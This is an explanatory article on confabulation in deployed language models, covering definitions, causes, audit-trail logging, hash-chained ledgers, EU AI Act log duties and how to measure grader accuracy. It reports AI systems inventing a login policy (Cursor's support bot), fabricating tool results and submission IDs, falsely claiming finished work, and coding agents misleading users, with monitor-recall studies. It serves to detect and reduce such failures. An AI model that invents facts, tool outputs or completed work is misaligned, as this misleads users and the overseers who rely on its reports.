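# Audit trails and guardrail classifiers against confabulation in deployed language models

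## What confabulation is and how logs and filters are meant to reduce it

A language model confabulates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The statement can be about the world, a document the model was given, or something the model has supposedly done. Most research papers call this "hallucination". Confabulation matters more once a company deploys the model, because a customer may act on an answer before anyone at the company has read it. In one family of defences, the operator logs the model's inputs and outputs, searches the log for recurring confabulations, removes the cause where it can find one, and puts an automatic filter between the model and the user to catch the rest.

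In a typical case from April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, written for Fortune, Goldman (2025) reported that customers who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. The trade publication eWeek quoted part of the email from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, in which Sam said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Michael Truell, a cofounder, acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. Goldman refers to multiple customers, while eWeek mentions one frustrated user. The repair depends greatly on whether the bot invented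 the policy once or for everyone who asked about logouts, and finding out requires a log of its emails.

### Competing definitions

The broadest official definition of confabulation comes from the 2024 generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It covers "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context, as well as invented logic or citations that support an answer.

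Researchers often use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The definition excludes misconceptions that the model absorbed in training and repeats every time. The paper's detector also misses such errors, because it works by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ.

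Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite. They count an error as a confabulation only if no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting they tried produced either the right answer or an expression of doubt. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the difference doesn't reflect rival schools of thought. NIST's broad sense is the practical one for someone running a deployed system, because a customer who gets a wrong answer is no better off if the next customer would have got a different wrong answer.

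Under any of these definitions, abstention (the model saying that it does not know, or cannot do something) should not count as confabulation, provided the stated reason is true. Researchers apply this distinction inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include cases where the model truthfully said it did not know.

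### Documents, the world, and the model's own actions

Many deployed systems give the model documents along with the question, such as a policy page, search results or a patient's file. An answer is grounded if those documents support each statement in it. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient reports that could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A grader needs only the answer and the documents to check groundedness. A grounded answer can still be false, for example if it relies on an out-of-date policy page.

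Detecting a false statement about the world requires an outside source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can also misreport its own actions. This has become a larger concern as operators connect models to tools, which are programs the model can call to look up a record or submit a form. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls, yet reported invented stocks of relief supplies (1,200 units of bottled water, 450 emergency medical kits) and the ID of a submission that did not exist. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) separates "false success", an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded, from "fabricated detail",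 concrete content for which the model never received the evidence. Refusals can also be false. If a bank's lookup tool returns a garbled balance and the model replies that it cannot access balances, it has invented a restriction. Such statements cannot be checked in a reference book, and the user usually has no other way to check them. Checking them requires a record of which tools ran and what they returned.

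### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer an explanation in two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. They compare this with an easier task: given a candidate statement, decide whether it is valid. Half of the examples in this task are true statements from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task after a fashion, if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts statements badly must also generate errors, and the bound is

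error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. For birthdays, each right date has 364 wrong ones, so the second term is small. Standard pretraining keeps δ small as well. That leaves the misclassification rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern. A corollary puts it in terms of data: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

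Confabulation is still avoidable in a finished product, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never confabulates. They argue that much of it survives the later training meant to fix it because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so a developer who tunes models to do well on such tests trains them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose deducting points for wrong answers, and training rewards that favour abstention rest on the same idea.

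The pretraining half of this account is a theorem that relies on idealised assumptions. The exam half is an argument about incentives. The survey of benchmarks makes it plausible, but no experiment in the paper shows a model guessing less once the scoring changes. The argument does fit what happened at Cursor, where the support bot's materials did not explain the logouts, so the bot was like a student facing an exam question outside the syllabus. Adding a search tool would not by itself remove the habit of guessing, because a search can also find nothing.

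### Failures that recur and failures that do not

Some confabulation is systematic, meaning that it recurs under identifiable conditions, such as a particular kind of question, tool failure or prompt rule. Removing the condition should eliminate all the errors that depend on it.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only an internal tool could supply, such as an account balance or a stock count, forced it to call the tool, and had the tool return nothing usable. On the 688 questions in their main analysis, 14.10% of replies either asserted a value or blamed a restriction that did not exist. The rate was zero when the tool's reply carried an error status and 45.3% when the status read "ok" but the value was blacked out. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded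 before it answered, cut the overall rate to 0.87%. These results show that a recurring error can depend almost entirely on a single fixable cause, but they don't estimate how often a live system invents values, because every tool call in the benchmark failed by design.

Sometimes the cause is the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs in which proprietary models had called no tool. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the episode before the tool could run, so the user would have read a result that the model only expected. Changing that software should help more than retraining the model. The open model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs through this software and in 93.5% through its native interface.

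Confabulation can recur as false answers to the same type of question, even when the answers differ. Asked the same birthday question three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false dates, which were arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. A log search for a repeated date would miss this pattern, but a search by type of question would find it.

Finding the pattern does not guarantee an easy repair either. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, using two fairly small models and trivia questions. The methods corrected 29.5% of the flagged errors that some rephrasing could also fix, and 3.9% of those that no rephrasing could fix. Facts the model lacks have to come from outside it, and methods that brought in outside knowledge did better on the errors that no rephrasing could fix, correcting about 20%.

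Sporadic confabulation has no recurring pattern for staff to find and fix. If an assistant misstates a delivery fee once in several thousand conversations, and the errors differ each time and have nothing else in common, staff can apologise to the customer but can't prevent the next error. Only a check on each answer before it is sent has a chance of catching it. A guardrail classifier is a model that does this by scoring the answer, which the system then delivers, blocks, replaces or escalates to a person.

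### The loop

Take an invented example. A shop runs an assistant that tells customers they can return goods for 60 days. The shop's policy allows 30.

The shop first needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the assistant's inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, and of every change to the system. The part that covers one request, from the customer's message to the delivered answer, is a trace. It may include a reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer. A grader, either a person or another model, then labels the logged answers, and the shop finds that the 60-day claim recurs in conversations about returns. Staff read the traces to find the cause. The model may not have received the policy page, or may have received an old version. A prompt rule about keeping customers happy might be leading the model to offer more generous terms.

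The repair depends on what they find. They might correct the prompt or the documents, train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, or have a guardrail classifier stop any answer about returns that the policy page does not support. They then measure again, first by replay, which means regenerating answers to the logged conversations with the changed system, and then by a fresh count in live traffic.

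OpenAI runs the measuring part of this loop at scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, settled on a grader prompt for each kind, and ran the same graders on real traffic after release. The graders must stay the same because a more lenient grader would lower the count just as a successful repair would. The count after release is also needed because the predicted rates were close to the real ones overall, but not in every case. For one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the rate in live traffic was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between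 the replay environment and the real one.

### Measuring a detector

Four numbers measure how well a classifier or grader works. In a hypothetical month, the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them confabulated, and a classifier scores them all.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

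The base rate is the share of all answers that are confabulated before any filtering, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of confabulated answers that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are confabulated, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Most of the answers the classifier stops are therefore sound, despite its high recall and low false alarm rate.

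Precision follows from the other three. With recall r, false alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

so the same classifier does worse wherever confabulation is rarer. Real base rates can be low. OpenAI's graders found "fabricated facts" in 267.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, or about 0.27%. (The figure the team first registered was 74, a copying error that they later corrected.) It describes only a slice of ChatGPT traffic, without business customers or conversations with attached files, and a support bot with thin documentation could do much worse. At that base rate the shop's classifier would have a precision below 5%, with roughly one real confabulation in every 22 answers it flagged.

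Repairs can also lower a filter's precision. If the shop removes 60 of the month's 100 confabulations by correcting the returns answer at its source, the classifier, with the same recall and false alarm rate, flags 36 confabulated answers and 498 sound ones. Customers get fewer false answers, but the classifier's precision drops from 15% to under 7%, and it flags three more sound answers a month than before the repair.

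## What an audit trail records and what it leaves out

To explain a wrong answer, staff need to see what the model received, what it did and what the customer read. A saved chat is seldom enough because it contains the question and the answer, but not the instructions, documents and tool results that the software gave the model.

### The fields of one trace

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives engineers a shared vocabulary for these records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model, a document search or a tool run, and several spans make up a trace. The conventions grade each field by how strongly they call for it. Software records a field with the lowest grade, "opt-in", only if the operator switches it on.

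| What to record | What it is for | Treatment by OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| User message and earlier turns | Shows what the customer asked and what else was in the conversation | Opt-in |
| Full system prompt | Shows any rule that could have prompted the claim | Opt-in |
| Retrieved passages, with versions | Shows which text the answer could have relied on | Opt-in; a document ID and relevance score, but no version |
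| Tool calls and raw results | Shows whether a lookup ran and what came back | Tool name recommended; arguments and results opt-in |
| Reasoning trace | May suggest which input the model relied on | No field of its own |
| Draft and delivered answer | Shows whether a filter or other software changed the text | Model's output opt-in; no field for the delivered version |
| Model version and sampling settings | Lets staff rerun the request and notice a change of model | Mostly recommended |
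| Classifier verdicts | Shows whether the guardrail checked the answer and how it scored | No field |

OpenTelemetry turns off every field that holds conversation text by default, because the text is bulky and often sensitive. A shop that installs standard logging and changes nothing will get model names, error types and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but it can't tell from these whether its assistant promised anyone 60 days. To keep the text, the shop can put it on the spans themselves, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and keep only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data.

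An operator can add the missing fields itself. The operator should record the classifier's score, threshold and version for every answer, including those that passed, because a log of only blocked answers would omit the confabulations that got through. The conventions still have "Development" status, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository where work on them continues, so the gaps in the table may close.

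### Tracing the "60 days" answer to its cause

At least four different faults could make the shop's assistant promise 60 days instead of 30, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | What staff would find in the trace |
|---|---|
| Outdated document | A retrieved passage contains "60 days", and its version is older than the current policy |
| Failed lookup | The policy tool never ran, or its raw result is empty, garbled or an error |
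| Leftover message | An earlier message contains "60 days", perhaps from an expired holiday offer |
| Pure invention | The model received the current policy, and "60 days" appears nowhere in its input |

The first step is to search everything the model received for "60", "sixty" and "two months". If one of these appears in a retrieved passage, staff need the passage as it stood at the time. A document ID alone can mislead them. Suppose the shop corrected its returns page the day after the conversation and kept the same ID. Anyone who opens that page now will read "30 days" and may conclude that the model invented the figure, when it had quoted the page accurately. Saving the passage itself, or a version number that leads to a stored copy, prevents this mistake.

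Failed lookups are also easy to miss because OpenTelemetry's error field applies only when an operation ends in an error. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, the failures that led to the most inventions carried an "ok" status, so they would look like normal calls under default logging. Staff need the raw result to see that it contained no policy.

Auditors should also compare the tool calls the model requested with those the software carried out. If the software ends the episode too early, as in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the model's output contains a request for the policy, but the trail has no matching tool span.

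A log shows a leftover message only if it records the conversation as the model received it. That version can differ from what the customer sees, because software often shortens or summarises long histories and may add hidden messages. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages must list them in the order the software sent them, which helps staff see what came just before the answer.

An auditor can conclude that a model purely invented a claim only by ruling out every other source, so this diagnosis requires the most complete record. If the system prompt is missing, for instance, the auditor can't rule out that a manager once wrote "60 days" into it. The reasoning trace may offer a clue, but it may not be truthful.

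Finding "60 days" in the input still doesn't prove that it caused the answer. The shop can test this by replaying the request, changing one thing at a time. If it regenerates the answer 20 times with the old policy page and gets "60 days" 18 times, then 20 times with the current page and never gets it, the old page very likely caused the answer. One run of each would prove little because the model's output varies between runs. Reusing a recorded random seed, the number that starts the random choices, makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it, according to OpenTelemetry's description.

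### Recording changes and approvals

The trace might show that the assistant used an outdated page, but not who put the page there or why nobody replaced it. For that, the shop needs the other part of the audit trail, the record of changes to the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping this record in a single ledger that lists technical events and human decisions in chronological order, under shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment.

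The design has three layers. In the first, called capture, small pieces of code attached to existing tools write an entry whenever a training run starts, a new version goes live, someone changes the prompt template or retrieval settings, a guardrail fires, or staff open an incident. People add entries too. An approval records who authorised a step, a risk waiver records a permitted exception to the usual controls, and an attestation records a statement such as "the evaluation is complete". Each of these human entries includes the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

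The second layer, storage, adds entries and never overwrites them. The third layer, use, lets an auditor filter the ledger by model or deployment, rebuild a timeline and compare two releases. An organisation can also attach rules to the format, for example that no high-risk system may go live without an earlier approval that covers it.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with an imaginary bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version, prompt and settings were active, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. A ledger lets it look up these facts, which would otherwise be scattered across code-release logs, configuration files and email threads. The bank must still interview staff and read other logs to learn why the assistant gave that advice. Ojewale and colleagues state explicitly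 that a record of the order of events does not establish that one event caused another.

### How chained hashes expose an edited entry

Someone may want to alter the ledger after a serious mistake, so the design uses hashes to make changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a very different one. The design uses SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

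Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the shop's ledger has three entries:

1. Staff load version 4 of the returns policy.
2. A manager approves a new prompt for 5% of customers.
3. The new prompt goes live.

Writing H for the hash function, the stored hashes are

h₁ = H(entry 1, "GENESIS")

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

where "GENESIS" is a fixed starting value. After complaints come in, someone changes "5%" to "100%" in entry 2, so that the wide release looks authorised. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets a value that differs from the stored h₂. If the culprit replaced h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still carries the old h₂. To hide the edit, the culprit has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end.

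Anyone who can write to the whole file can alter an entry and recalculate the hashes, because the calculation involves no secret. A plain hash chain also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the latest entries, since the shorter chain is still consistent. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would confirm that nobody had truncated the trail, but for entries cut from the end this holds only if someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere. They also propose stronger protection, including cryptographic signatures and depositing hashes with an outside timestamping service. Someone who rewrote the file would then also have to forge a signature or alter a record held by someone else.

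Hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that staff logged every event. If a developer changes the prompt through a route that the capture code doesn't cover, the hash chain will have no gap where the change is missing.

The accompanying open-source Python library implements only part of this design. It records training runs, registers datasets, logs requests to a model server and lets staff enter approvals from the command line. All entries go into a single hash-chained file, and a checking function reports the position of the first mismatch. The library does not include the signatures or the outside timestamps.

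The paper includes a short sample log that shows the parts working together. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no figures for speed or storage. They also report no trial in a live company and no test of whether auditors found the cause of a failure faster, leaving field experiments to future work. The paper therefore shows that such a ledger is feasible but provides no evidence that it reduces confabulation.

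To protect privacy, the library logs hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, instead of the full text. This is a serious limitation for diagnosing confabulation. An operator can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of an answer is genuine, provided the copy is exact to the last character, but can't use it to recover an answer that nobody saved. The full design allows for references to fuller logs under stricter access, and an operator would need those logs for the diagnosis.

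### Where the record has gaps

Deleting an input can make it impossible to check the output. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which was built on OpenAI's Whisper model, erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. Whisper sometimes inserts sentences that nobody spoke. A doctor who remembers the visit may notice an invented sentence, but an auditor who has only the transcript a month later can't tell a plausible invention from something the patient said.

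The privacy concern is legitimate because support chats and consultations are full of personal details. Ojewale and colleagues advise operators to keep as little personal content as possible and to prefer metadata over raw text. As a workable compromise, an operator can store the text separately, with an expiry date, and put only its hash in the permanent ledger. The operator can then delete a customer's messages without breaking the chain. After that, nobody can check the answers that depended on those messages, so the expiry date should leave time for people to complain and for staff to investigate.

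Contracts can also limit what survives. Under a zero-retention agreement, the model's provider does not keep prompts and answers after serving the request. The shop can still keep its own copy, but it can't ask the provider for a trace it failed to save. If the shop has also promised its own customers not to keep prompts and answers, there may be no copy anywhere.

Some of the record never reaches the operator. OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning text of its reasoning models since it released the first of them, o1, in 2024, and provides summaries instead. An operator using one of these models can log the summary but cannot compare it with the original.

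A change of model can be just as hard to see. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the operator requested and the model that answered. In its example values, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the answering model is a dated version, "gpt-4-0613". If the log keeps only the first name, it will not show a switch from one dated version to the next, and staff may blame their own prompt for a new error. The second field depends on what the provider reports, so it will not show a change to the model or its surrounding software if the provider keeps the same name. Operators can partly remedy this by sending the same fixed set of questions every day and watching for a shift in the answers.

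Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps 5% at random, it can expect to have traces for about five of a month's 100 confabulated answers, and there is a 95% chance that it has no trace for any particular complaint. The fields OpenTelemetry lists as important for deciding which spans to keep are all known at the start, such as the type of operation and the requested model, and none of them indicates whether the answer will be false. The shop could instead wait until the answer exists and keep every trace with a complaint, an empty tool result or a high classifier score. It would still need a random sample as well, because suspicious cases alone can't show how common confabulation is.

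### What European law requires

In the European Union, the most detailed legal duties to keep such logs apply to "high-risk" systems, and they require less than the fields listed above. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial unplanned modification, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation.

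The article does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or the text of answers. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out what to log to meet the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide interprets the first purpose as a reason to log individual model runs, so that the provider can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Under that interpretation, a language model's log would need at least some content, or a reference to it.

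Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. (The law firm Taylor Wessing lists this minimum under Article 12, which sets no retention period.) The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

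Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk as the Act defines it, even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

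An assistant that answers questions about returns would not normally fall into either group, so these articles would not require the shop to keep any traces.

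## Finding and counting recurring confabulation in logs

Even if the shop keeps its traces without being legally required to, it still has to find the false answers in them. In a month with 10,000 answers and 100 confabulations, someone reading traces at random will see about 99 sound answers for each false one, and the first few false ones may look like unrelated slips. Operators with a lot of traffic therefore leave most of the reading to models. They sample traces, search them for failures without a fixed list of what to look for, group the failures, write a grader for each group, compare the grader's labels with people's, and then count the failures.

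### Drawing the sample

A random sample shows how common confabulation is, but a small one contains few failures to learn from. The shop can add every trace that looks suspicious, as long as it weights the results when estimating the overall rate. Suppose the policy tool returned nothing for 200 of the month's 10,000 answers. Staff read all 200 and find 60 confabulations. They also read a random 5% of the other 9,800 answers, or 490, and find two. Pooling the two groups gives 62 confabulations in 690 answers, or 9%, but each of the 490 represents 20 answers, so the better estimate is 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 in 10,000, or 1%. This estimate is rough because 40 of the 100 are based on only two cases. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of weighting for failures too rare to appear in a plain random sample.

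User complaints are another source of suspicious cases. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, and reruns them with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often the new model makes any factual error in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user reported. The second rate measures systematic confabulation more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Neither rate applies to ordinary traffic, because the set contains only conversations that users had flagged for errors.

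The sample should also cover several weeks. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time, which may explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a team that compares the week before a fix with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the fix.

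### Searching for failures nobody has named

A grader designed to detect invented return policies will miss other confabulations. To find those, the operator has a model read each trace with a broader question, such as whether the answer misrepresents the documents, the world or the assistant's own actions. In Williams and colleagues' procedure, an automated audit proposes new kinds of misbehaviour, and an independent check tests whether each one falls outside the existing categories.

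A general search is weaker than a search for something specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this on a monitor that scores misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. The team took examples that people had already labelled, deleted the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still flagged a problem in most of the severity 3 examples, scoring 95% of them at least 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts scored 3 or 4, so most of these cases would have gone unread. OpenAI is working on extra stages that pass unusual cases with lower scores to reviewers. The test concerned coding agents that overstep their instructions or mislead users about their work, so the figures may not carry over to a support bot. But the shop could reasonably have people review any odd answer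 that fits no known category, even if it seems minor.

### Grouping what turns up

The audit might produce several hundred short descriptions of errors. Grouping them by wording alone would separate a promise of 60 days from a promise of 45, although both may come from the same failed lookup, so it helps to record the situation as well as the error. For its coding agents, OpenAI defined groups by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flagged classifications, and the team could trace much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to specific behaviors, such as treating existing work as the model's own.

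How often a model confabulates can depend heavily on the output format the prompt demands. In an experiment reported in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI asked models questions about charts after removing the charts. GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as only an integer, and 54% of the time with looser formats. GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time in both cases. If an auditor grouped such failures only by topic, they would look like invented numbers about many unrelated charts. Recording the format as well would reveal a likely cause.

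Software can do much of this grouping. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise a chosen attribute of each conversation in a large set, such as what the user asked for. It converts the summaries to numerical vectors, groups those that lie close together, and has a model name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. The output shows the topics and their sizes, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its model Claude, but an operator could have a similar system summarise what each answer claimed without support. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that are too small, which would also hide a rare confabulation.

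Docent, released in 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, is better suited to reading individual cases. The user gives it transcripts of agent runs and a question in plain language, such as where the agent claimed to have done something it had not. A model searches each transcript, and Docent groups similar matches and links them to the relevant passages. Neither tool can establish that an answer is false if the evidence is missing from the transcript.

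### Writing a grader and checking it against people

Once a group is worth tracking, someone writes a grader prompt that defines the failure, specifies which parts of the trace the model should use, and requests a label. The definition determines what gets counted. Williams and colleagues' grader for "fabricated facts" flags an answer only if the model presents information as true when its own reasoning indicates that it is false. It would not flag an answer based on an outdated policy if the model's reasoning treated that policy as current. To catch that error, the shop would need a grader that compares each promise with the policy in force on that day.

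Measured improvement can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI found that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so it had more chances to get one wrong. Operators whose users act on whole responses should count the responses that contain errors.

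People then label some of the same traces without seeing the grader's verdicts. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had rated at severity 3, running the monitor ten times on each, and measured a recall of 97.6%. At the same threshold, recall on 63 borderline transcripts was 69%, so results from clear cases alone overstate how much the monitor catches. With only 21 clear cases, a grader with a true recall of 87% would still catch all of them about one time in 20.

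This checking takes a lot of reading when confabulations are rare. At a base rate of 1%, staff would have to read about 10,000 random answers to find 100 confabulations on which to measure recall. Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that a grader flags fewer than one in 1,000 sound answers, staff need to test it on about 3,000 sound answers and find that it flags none.

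### Correcting the count for the grader's mistakes

The share of answers that a grader flags is not the share that are confabulated. It includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the grader missed. Specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate, or the share of sound answers that the grader correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of confabulation is b, then

flagged rate = recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

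The first term is the confabulated answers that the grader catches, and the second is the sound answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for b gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a grader flags 0.5% of the shop's answers and its recall is 0.9. If its specificity is 0.998, the estimated true rate is 0.003 / 0.898, or about 0.33%. If its specificity is 0.995, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. The two specificities differ by three false alarms per 1,000 sound answers. On a test set of 500 sound answers, the first would produce about one false alarm and the second two or three, so a test of that size is too small to distinguish them.

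The shop can avoid most of this problem by having staff read a random sample of the flagged answers. If they read 200 and confirm 120, precision is 60%, so correctly flagged confabulations make up about 0.3% of all answers. Dividing by the recall of 0.9 to include those the grader missed gives 0.33% again. Reading a few hundred answers gives a usable estimate of precision, whereas measuring a false alarm rate of 0.2% directly would take thousands. Staff have to repeat the check after each repair, because precision falls as confabulation becomes rarer.

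Grader errors matter less when comparing rates over time. If the grader's error rates are the same before and after a repair, subtracting one flagged rate from the other largely cancels the false alarms, and the fall in the true rate is the fall in the flagged rate divided by (recall + specificity − 1). But the grader's error rates may change. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it saw a rise in fabricated facts but suspected that its own removal of personal details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

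### What OpenAI counted in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues made the fullest public count of this kind, analysing about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

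The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and all API traffic. A shop that builds its assistant on an OpenAI model would normally use the API, so the study covers no traffic like the shop's. It also omits requests to summarize an uploaded contract or report, where ungrounded claims are an obvious risk.

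GPT-5 Thinking, set to a high level of reasoning effort, did the grading. There was one grader for each of 20 categories, and each labelled only the last answer in a conversation. Eleven of the categories cover disallowed or otherwise harmful content, such as harassment. These seven concern false statements:

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.4, flagged per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
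| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents a result and credits it to a tool | 206.8 |
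| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched | 35.2 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | Claims first-hand physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | Tells the user that it is working in the background when it is not | 8.3 |

The rates can't be added together to get a total, because an answer that reports an invented search result as fact could count both as a fabricated fact and as lying about tools.

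With 700,000 turns, chance has little effect on these figures. The rate for fabricated facts corresponds to about 2,250 flagged turns, and sampling alone would move it by about 13 per 100,000 in either direction. Grader error could matter far more. Williams and colleagues report the graders' output without the correction above, and describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the grader for fabricated facts was "known to have lower precision". If that grader wrongly flagged 0.25% of sound answers and caught 90% of fabrications, the true rate would be about 81 per 100,000 instead of 322.

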